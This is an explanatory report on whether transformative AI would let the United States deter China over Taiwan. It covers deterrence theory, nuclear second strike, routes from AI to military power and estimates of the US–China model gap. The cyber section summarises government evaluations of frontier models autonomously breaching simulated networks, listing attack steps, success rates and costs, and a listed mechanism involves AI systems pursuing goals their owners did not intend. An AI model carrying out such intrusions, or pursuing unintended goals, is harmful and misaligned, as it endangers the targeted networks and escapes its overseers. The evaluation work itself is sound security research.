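# Could transformative AI give the United States a deterrence advantage over China?

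## Deterrence, transformative AI and the argument that joins them

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained. The hardest case between the United States and China is Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims and has never ruled out taking by force. Some American technologists and strategists expect that if the United States builds very powerful AI first, it will be able to deter China much more easily. A few expect such AI to let Washington dictate terms to every rival. Their argument combines an old theory about what restrains governments with a forecast about a technology that does not exist yet.

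### What deterrence requires

Strategists usually name four requirements for deterrence. The defender needs the capability to defeat an attack or hurt the attacker. It needs credibility, which means the adversary believes the defender would use that capability. It has to communicate which acts would bring a response. And it has to assure the adversary that holding back will leave it better off, because a government that expects to lose just as much either way has little reason to hold back. American policy on Taiwan includes such an assurance. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) combines a commitment to deter a war over the island with the long-standing position that Washington does not support "any unilateral change to the status quo" in the Taiwan Strait.

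A little arithmetic shows how the parts fit together. Let V be what Taiwan is worth to Beijing, p the chance that an invasion succeeds, C the cost of the fighting, H the further harm that the United States threatens in return, q the chance that Washington carries out that threat, and S what Beijing expects to get by leaving things as they are. Deterrence holds when

pV − C − qH < S.

Suppose V is 100, p is 0.6, C is 30, H is 40, q is 0.5 and S is zero. An attack is then worth 60 − 30 − 20 = 10, and Beijing gains by attacking. If better defences cut p to 0.4, the attack is worth −10 and deterrence holds. Now suppose Beijing comes to believe that if it waits, it will never again be able to resist the United States, and so lowers S to −20. Attacking, at −10, then looks better than waiting, even though the defences have not changed.

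The numbers are invented and no government decides this way, but the inequality has two implications for AI. First, every term is Beijing's own estimate, so a weapon that Beijing has not heard of, or does not believe in, has no deterrent effect. Second, the prospect of a large American advantage can lower both sides of the inequality at once, so its net effect on deterrence is hard to predict.

### Denial, punishment and compellence

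In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes an attack look likely to fail. In a conflict over Taiwan, this would rely on mines, missiles, submarines and drones that could sink an invasion fleet in the strait. Denial works by lowering p and raising C. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return whether or not the attack succeeds, such as an embargo on China's oil and trade, strikes on the mainland or, at the extreme, the use of nuclear weapons. Punishment works through q and H.

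Snyder thought threats of denial were easier to believe than threats of punishment. In a war over Taiwan, for example, an American commander who fires missiles at Chinese landing ships is using them for their intended purpose. A president who bombs the mainland after Taipei has fallen risks retaliation against American bases or cities and does not get the island back. Published US policy leans towards denial. The White House promised a military "capable of denying aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain", the line of islands that runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?* quotes the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy as calling for "a strong denial defense" along the same island chain.

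The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote much of the theory of nuclear bargaining, introduced the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966) for threats meant to make an adversary do something or give something up. "Do not invade Taiwan" is deterrence, while "remove the missiles facing Taiwan" or "shut down your AI programme" is compellence, which Schelling considered harder. A government that gives in to a deterrent threat can carry on as before and say it never meant to attack, but one that gives in to a compellent threat has to back down in public, by a deadline, with no guarantee that another demand won't follow. People who hope AI will provide an advantage tend to move from deterrence to compellence without acknowledging the change, but an advantage big enough to deter might be much too small to compel.

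### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and science on the scale of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the term roughly this way in 2016. The definition is based on AI's effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, but definitions differ in how much they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses the term for systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, uses it for the ability to replace human cognitive labour. That is a much higher standard, because a system could match people at many tasks without being able to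 do the rest of their work.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls it hypothetical. He reports that many leaders of the top AI companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. He writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if they are right, though other researchers doubt it.

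The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said the office's mission had not changed. Official uses of the term "superintelligence" are therefore poor evidence that anyone in government is planning for what Segal describes.

### Second strike and mutual assured destruction

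Nuclear weapons limit what any military advantage over China could achieve. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. It depends less on how many warheads a country owns than on how many would survive and could still receive an order to launch. A country with 200 warheads that lost 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack would still have ten, enough to destroy ten cities. The attacker would therefore need near-perfect success, and would need to be confident of it before striking.

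Countries protect their retaliatory forces by burying them, moving them around or hiding them at sea. When two rivals both have forces that would survive an attack, neither can start a nuclear war without suffering ruin, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes the survivability of these forces as one of the structural pillars of mutual assured destruction. It treats the contest between those who hide nuclear forces and those who look for them as being as old as the nuclear age, and AI as something that could help either side.

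*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), offers a thought experiment about what AI might do to that pillar. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate. That would happen before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. Faster science threatens every country's hidden forces, including these American submarines, unless one country gets the results well before the others and keeps them.

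Mutual assured destruction does not rule out smaller wars. Snyder argued in the 1960s that it might even encourage them, since each side may trust the other not to escalate. Later writers named this the stability-instability paradox. China's nuclear forces could deter the United States from striking deep into the Chinese mainland but still leave it free to fight Chinese ships in the Taiwan Strait. U.S. nuclear forces could limit China in the same way, deterring attacks on the U.S. homeland but not a war at sea.

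### Three meanings of "advantage"

An AI advantage over China may mean better odds of defeating an attack on Taiwan. It may instead mean nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm China's nuclear forces so thoroughly that retaliation would be negligible, or general preponderance, an economy and a scientific base far ahead of China's. A country can have any one of these without the others.

If AI let thousands of cheap drones find and hit landing craft even when the Chinese military jammed their radio links, an invasion of Taiwan would be much less likely to succeed. But China's missile submarines and mobile launchers would be as safe as before, so the United States would not gain nuclear primacy.

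The Korean War is a historical example of the reverse case. In late 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none, while the Soviet Union, China's ally, had only a handful. Mao sent his army into Korea anyway, and it drove the American-led forces out of the North. The American nuclear advantage could hardly have been larger, yet it neither deterred China from entering a regional war nor won that war on the ground.

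A country can also be richer and stronger overall without having the advantage in a particular conflict. The White House put the American economy at $30 trillion and called the country's military the most powerful in the world, but in the same document it worried about a balance of forces in the western Pacific so unfavourable "as to make defending that island [Taiwan] impossible". Wealth may be in a form that doesn't readily produce weapons. If the United States grew rich on AI software, it would still have to build or buy missiles. China has more shipyards, more manufacturing capacity and a larger industrial workforce, as Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, pointed out in DefenseScoop's *New U.S. defense strategy ‘barely mentions technology’* (2026).

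Some authors mean a decisive strategic advantage, which includes all three and goes further. Its holder would have a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival with acceptable losses. That is a claim about compellence, and evidence that AI improves the defence of Taiwan does very little to support it.

### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case that transformative AI would give the United States a deterrence advantage over China needs the following.

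1. The United States leads. It reaches the capabilities that matter before China does, and by enough time for the gap to count. A lead may lie in models, in computing power or in fielded forces, and people often cite the first two as if they were the third. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, treated the matter as settled in September 2026: "The U.S. tech sector is ahead. It's going to stay ahead," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

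2. The lead becomes usable force. CNAS argues that AGI would not turn into geopolitical power by itself. The state that had it would need to apply it to specific valuable tasks, at a lower cost than other ways of doing them, and sometimes the conversion might not work. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

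3. The force counts despite China's nuclear weapons. Either it is useful below the level at which Beijing would consider nuclear use, or it is good enough to take away China's second-strike capability. These are very different standards.

4. China sees the advantage and believes in it. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft caught the fallout on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to accept it. The Modern War Institute essay recalls this episode to make the point that nobody is likely to have an equivalent filter for superintelligence.

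5. China does not act first or offset the advantage. Beijing could copy the technology, sabotage it, build more missiles, or attack while it still likes its chances. Pruet and colleagues observe that if AI's benefits arrive gradually, the country behind has little to gain by striking at its rival's programme. If they expect an abrupt and decisive jump, the incentive to strike early grows.

6. All of this happens before it is needed. The Pentagon has warned that China is getting ready to be able to "fight and win a war on Taiwan by the end of 2027", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’* records. A date for readiness is not a decision to attack. But AI that reaches American forces in 2035 cannot deter a war in 2028, except in so far as Beijing anticipates it, and anticipation may hasten the war instead.

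The argument needs all six premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. As an illustration, someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give the conclusion about 26 per cent (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90 per cent each, the result is 53 per cent. This calculation does not assume that the premises are independent, since each figure already takes the earlier premises as given.

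How strong the premises must be depends on the advantage in question. To compel China to disarm, the United States would need a long lead and a disarming capability that Beijing could not doubt, and China would have to see this coming and not respond. Making an invasion of Taiwan somewhat riskier would require far less, and might not require a lead at all. If AI makes ships easier to sink than to protect, Taiwan's defenders would gain even if the United States and China had the same AI, because China has to cross the water to invade. Whether AI would favour the defender in this way is an open question, separate from which country has the best model.

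### Who relies on the argument

The boldest versions of the argument come from people in or near the AI industry. Pruet and colleagues point to two widely read works, *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Both explore how rapid progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper also from 2025, starts from a similar fear but argues that the world needs a new security regime, because other countries would find the prospect of one country's dominance intolerable. The OpenAI paper is more cautious. It does not predict dates or end-states, and it reports that none of the national-security experts interviewed for it felt confident predicting what AI would do to international security.

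The opinion article in The Cipher Brief rejects the idea that AI has a single threshold that would give whoever crosses it a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. It holds that AI is a continuous technology, and that armed forces need models suited to particular tasks more than they need the best model. The article also accuses Washington of pursuing superintelligence for the sake of permanent dominance, a charge that goes beyond what the government has published.

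The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that makes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments, describes a race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". The government's *AI Action Plan* web page changes the last phrase to "economic and security benefits". Both versions claim a general advantage without specifying the military gains. One practical step in the plan does bear on fielded forces. It tells the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American and rival security establishments have adopted AI. Commenting on that passage, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that the United States has no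 standing capacity to make such comparisons for emerging technologies. If he is right, the government is not set up to measure any military lead in AI that officials claim.

In their March 2026 threat assessment, the intelligence agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI. They wrote that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

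The National Security Strategy comes closest to the deterrence argument. The White House described economic and technological preeminence as the surest way, "in the long term", to prevent a large-scale war. It listed AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the fields that will decide future military power, and called for research investment in them without specifying a mission or date. For Taiwan, it called for more familiar measures: military overmatch if possible, access to allied ports, higher allied spending and a revived arms industry.

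In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Two weeks later it released its *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which is supposed to set priorities for the whole force. Pettyjohn told DefenseScoop that this document mentions AI once, "for factories, not warfighting". DefenseScoop counted more than 70 references to technology in some form in the 2022 edition and more than 20 in the 2018 edition. CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* adds that the new edition does not directly mention Taiwan.

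The US government has said many times that leading in AI is vital to security, but it has not published a plan to deter China with AI that it does not yet have. The public evidence therefore does not show that Washington is relying on future AI to defend Taiwan, though classified plans may differ.

The official language also risks weakening American assurances to China. The defence strategy, as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, states that the American goal is "not to dominate China", and the White House rejected global domination as an "ill-fated concept". Yet the same administration calls for global dominance in AI. An American official can easily reconcile these positions, since dominance in a technology is not domination of a country. It is less clear that a Chinese official would, particularly one who has read the American writers who think the first leads to the second. The two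 governments have nonetheless begun to talk about limits. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

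## How an AI lead is supposed to become military dominance

Much of the debate about AI and military power builds on or responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have "a decisive military advantage".

Aschenbrenner starts from the fact that software can be copied. A country with one AI system as good as a top scientist would soon have, in his estimate, billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they would make decades of military progress in a few years. He compares this to squeezing twentieth-century military history, from horses and trenches to stealth aircraft, into less than ten years. A rival one to three years behind in AI could then be a generation behind in weapons.

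Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a large technological lead does in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, by his reckoning, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. He puts its losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The technology was fairly ordinary: guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights. He thinks a lead of mere months might be decisive if AI improves fast enough, but concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

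The comparison with the Gulf War is weaker than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology produced such lopsided losses only because Iraqi forces also made mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly and failing to post sentries. US Marines in much older tanks also had very few losses. And the coalition had given Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. Saddam Hussein could see the forces gathering against him and stayed, so the technological lead that won the war had not been enough to make him withdraw beforehand.

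*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws on similar expectations in describing "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority in everything short of nuclear weapons. A country with subnuclear dominance could win at sea, in the air and in cyberspace, but its rival would still have nuclear missiles and could threaten to use them. This is easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's further claim that superintelligence could take out the missiles as well.

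Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting the hardware to do the same. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that its adversaries would eventually prefer to accept the same bargain and give up competing, which makes the strategy a form of compellence, even if the terms are generous.

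All of these proposals depend on turning AI into military power. The four main routes in the literature are faster weapons research, cyber operations, better planning and cheap mass production.

### Faster weapons research

The best case for this route concerns problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, lists designing shaped charges, breaking codes and detecting undersea vehicles. In its hypothetical example, half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, look for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used encryption. A very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars,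 or about 30 cents each. At those prices, an AI idea would be worth trying even if it were three million times less likely to work than the team's.

AI has already produced jumps of this kind in civilian science. Generous and colleagues note that the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, predictions would not have matched the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, until the 2070s. They also cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a speed-up that better hardware alone would not have produced until 2045.

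But these were prediction problems, and both systems learned from decades of existing measurements. No such record exists for a new kind of missile. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not yet led to a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that a country that made one would keep it secret. Some researchers doubt that AI accelerates science at all. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that if AI gets better predictions out of wrong theories, scientists may hold on to those theories for longer.

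Suppose, though, that AI does make research almost free. A rule from computing known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, limits how much that would help. If a share p of a job runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-year weapons programme might consist of eight years of analysis, design and paperwork, followed by two years of testing and building. If AI did the first eight years' work instantly, the programme would still take two years. It could not run more than five times faster, however many automated scientists the country added.

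By the same formula, Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in less than a decade requires weapons development as a whole to run more than ten times faster, so the part that AI cannot speed up must be less than 10 per cent of the total. Gaining 25 years on a rival in two years would require that share to be 8 per cent or less. For large weapons, the real share looks much bigger. Generous and colleagues report that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, and that the first Columbia-class submarine, which the US Navy began building in 2020, is due in 2031. Designing the submarine instantly would not shorten those eleven years of construction.

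AI could also shorten testing and building, which would raise the limit on how much faster the programme could run. If it halved the last two years in the example, the programme would run ten times faster, and if it halved them again, twenty times. Simulation can replace some tests. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and relied on computer models to maintain its warheads for decades, though it had data from more than a thousand earlier explosions to check the models against. Engineers could also test many prototypes at once, or ask the AI for designs that are easy to build, even if they perform slightly worse.

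Testing limits how much AI can speed up weapons development. If AI produces a hundred promising missile designs where engineers used to produce one, all hundred need time on the same few test ranges. Some tests are also hard to shorten. To learn whether a rocket motor will survive five years in a hot warehouse, engineers can heat it to speed up the ageing, but then they have to assume that heat does the same damage as time. So the research route is most plausible for weapons that are mostly software, or small and cheap enough to test by the hundred. For example, a drone's guidance code might improve every week while the submarine fleet barely changed.

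### Cyber operations

A cyber weapon is almost all software, so Amdahl's law hardly limits it. Aschenbrenner expects "superhuman hacking that can cripple much of an adversary's military force". Cyberattack is also the route with the best public measurements, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In *The Last Ones*, which imitates a corporate network, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this takes 32 steps, including scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's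 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also solved *Cooling Tower*, a range focused on industrial control systems.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, *Zero Energy*, without planting a way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two did.

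| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

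Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on *Zero Energy*, a range that represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details for the domains, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

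These results are striking, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers them "a floor, not a ceiling". But they are poor evidence about a defended military network. On the first two ranges, the model started with access to the network and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Zero Energy* had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was watching or responding. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that clashed with the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security team, though he thought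 the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

A military target adds difficulties that no AISI range includes. An air-defence network may have no connection to the internet, so the attacker first needs physical access, perhaps through a supplier or a spy. The network may also run on equipment whose manuals no model has been trained on. To keep China's radars down for a fortnight, the attack would have to work at a chosen hour and keep working while the defenders unplug machines, switch to radio and restore backups.

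Armies also depend on more ordinary systems. An invasion of Taiwan would need ports, railways, fuel depots and payrolls, and many of their computer systems are probably more like a company's network than a missile battery's. The AISI results more readily support the idea that AI-assisted attacks could delay loading by several days than Aschenbrenner's picture of hackers shutting down whole armed forces. Such delays might also help deter an invasion if Beijing expected them. But Chinese hackers could use similar models against American bases, and Haigh expects openly downloadable models to reach comparable skill during 2027.

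### Planning further ahead than the opponent

Pruet and colleagues describe a less familiar route to military dominance. They define a planner's horizon as how many decisions ahead it can reliably judge consequences, given limited time, computing power and information. Many operations contain traps, moves that look good at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. Trap depth is how many decisions ahead a planner must look to see the danger.

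In an invented example, an attacker can land at a well-defended beach or at a port that the defender has left suspiciously quiet. Landing at the beach is worth 2 points to the attacker, however far ahead the attacker looks.

| Decisions ahead | What happens at the port | What the port seems worth to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Troops land almost unopposed | 3 |
| 2 | Supply ships follow them in | 5 |
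| 3 | The defender withdraws and blows up the road bridges | 4 |
| 4 | The defender mines the harbour entrance, and the army runs out of fuel | −6 |

A planner that looks one, two or three decisions ahead chooses the port, but one that looks four ahead chooses the beach. Improving the planner from one decision to three therefore changes nothing, while adding a fourth changes the whole campaign. This is how a smooth increase in computing power could produce a sudden jump in military results. If the defender can see five decisions ahead and knows that the attacker sees only three, it can set traps that the attacker will walk into. Pruet and colleagues add that such traps become worth setting when the defender gains a lot if the enemy falls for them and loses little if it doesn't.

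The mechanism is sound in theory, but it comes without measurements of trap depth in real operations, and war is hard to predict many steps ahead. If a planner has a 90 per cent chance of predicting each step correctly, and errors are independent, it gets four steps right 66 per cent of the time and ten steps right 35 per cent of the time. Past that point, better intelligence about the enemy may help more than a better model. A commander who suspects that the other side plans further ahead can also keep large reserves and distrust quiet ports. These precautions have drawbacks, so the side that plans further ahead still gains an advantage, but a smaller one than the table suggests.

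### Cheap mass production

Aschenbrenner's last route to military dominance is industrial production. Once robots can do physical work, they can build more robots and factories, and he imagines "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". The RAND researchers Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat quantity against quality as one of four basic contests that AI could reshape in war, along with hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against defence. Quantity matters a great deal in the Taiwan Strait, where a defender with enough cheap drones could withstand losing most of them.

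This route is probably the slowest. Aschenbrenner thinks growth rates could reach tens of per cent a year. If the American economy grew by 30 per cent a year and China's by 5 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of about 8.5 in ten years, but by less than 2 in the first three. Robot factories that doubled their output every year would produce eight times as much after three years and about a thousand times as much after ten. The early gains would have to come from existing plants, which need explosives, motors, magnets and electricity as well as software.

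China is already good at mass production. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. According to the Cipher Brief article, China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. If both countries had similar AI, the one with more factories to automate might well gain more from it. To gain an advantage this way, the United States would therefore need an AI lead that lasts long enough for it to build the factories.

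### Is there a threshold?

The Cipher Brief article denies that AI has a decisive threshold. Pruet and colleagues set out this disagreement more precisely, with two limiting cases and one in between. In the first, AI improves gradually as a country puts in more resources. In the second, capability jumps, and a small lead can be worth a great deal. In the middle case, "spiky" AI is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as cyber security. The AISI results fit the middle case best. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved *Zero Energy* and its successors almost always did, which looks like a threshold, but only for one kind of task.

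A technology that improves gradually, without crossing a threshold, could still produce dominance if enough improvements arrived together and the other side could not catch up in time. The coalition's technology in the 1991 Gulf War had improved step by step over decades, and no single invention put it ahead. Gradual improvements can also have abrupt effects in battle. If a country fires 100 missiles at a port, raising the share that the defences stop from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the number that get through from ten to one.

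The harder objection is about conversion. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study of August 2026, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. He calls his method informed speculation, so his doubt that AGI would turn into power by itself is an argument and not an experimental finding. He identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between Washington and Beijing:

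1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. greater influence over the world's information
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their owners did not intend
5. downstream political effects.

Only the third is directly military, and it covers the research, cyber and planning routes. The mass production route depends on the first. The fourth could leave the leading country worse off, because a government that rushed a system into its command networks would be the first to suffer if it misbehaved. The fifth could also help or hurt the leading country. A country that grew rich from AI while millions of its people lost their jobs might have more money for its armed forces but less public support for a war over Taiwan.

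Aschenbrenner could answer that Stokes is describing AGI at roughly human level, and that superintelligence would find ways around slow factories and cautious officials. That may be true, but the claim is very hard to test before superintelligence exists. It also assumes that the most intelligent system available can substitute for whatever else is in short supply, which Amdahl's law gives reason to doubt.

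### What would tell the two views apart

Both sides of this debate expect models to keep improving, but they disagree about how much military power each improvement yields, so more benchmark scores will not settle it.

The useful measure of AI's effect on weapons research is the time from a military requirement to a weapon that has passed its tests. If laboratories with the best AI cut the time for a warhead modification from ten years to two, Aschenbrenner's forecast would look much stronger. If they produced ten times as many designs but the weapon still took nine years, the bottleneck would lie outside design, as his critics expect. Governments probably hold the best data, and much of it is secret.

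For cyber operations, AISI or a military counterpart could run the same models against copies of real command networks, with human defenders who also have AI. The test should measure how long the attacker keeps the system down. AISI said in May that it was developing ranges with active defences, which would cover part of this.

War games could test the planning route. Two equally skilled staffs would play the same campaign many times, one with a better model, and the organisers would gradually widen the gap between the models. If the better-equipped staff's results improved steadily as the gap widened, a short lead would give a modest advantage. A sudden jump at some gap would be evidence for trap depth, especially if it still appeared when the organisers gave both staffs some false reports and withheld others.

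A munitions plant that multiplies its output without a matching rise in workers or building time would be evidence that AI can enable mass production. A robot assembling a drone in a demonstration is weaker evidence, because a plant also has to obtain the motors and explosives.

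## Whether the United States would be first, and by how much

Every route from AI to military dominance depends on the United States getting there well before China. The two countries compete on at least four things: model quality, computing power, how widely their economies use AI, and manufacturing. The United States leads on models and computing power, China leads on manufacturing, and it is hard to tell which leads on AI use.

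### The gap in models

Since 2023, every model to set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has been American. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates from 2026 appear to differ. In May, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Press claims ranged from two to seven months for much of the year. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might grow to nine.

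Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones to estimate China's lag behind the United States. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but only one from almost seven months earlier on a simulated attack on a whole network. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

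Most published estimates of the gap can also understate how long the follower would need to catch up, because they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. A military planner needs the forward-looking figure, which can be longer. For example, Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and a follower improving at that rate would take about seven months to make up 8 points.

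A new American model can widen the measured gap even when Chinese progress has not slowed, as happened in April 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap between Kimi and the best model in Epoch's table grew from about 6 points to nearly 8. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi ran from 148 to 159, so the gap for any single model is a rough estimate.

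Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6 per cent in June, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at around 3 per cent in October. But in November, Tom's Hardware reported scores on another index, Artificial Analysis's, of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, a gap of 28 per cent. If one model gets 97 per cent of a test right and another gets 94, they look close, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. A percentage gap also doesn't show how long it would take to close.

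Public benchmarks may understate the American lead. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost half. It also noted that outside companies hosting Chinese models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

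Outsiders cannot measure models that laboratories have not released. American companies often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead. China could also have a secret model, perhaps built for its armed forces, that appears on no index. The closed models that Chinese companies sell are weak evidence about classified ones, but they do not suggest that China has stronger models in secret. In Epoch's data from spring 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, below the open Kimi K2.6.

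An American lead of six to nine months fits most of this evidence. The lead could be longer in cyber operations. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's newer model well behind on these tasks.

### Computing power, adoption and manufacturing

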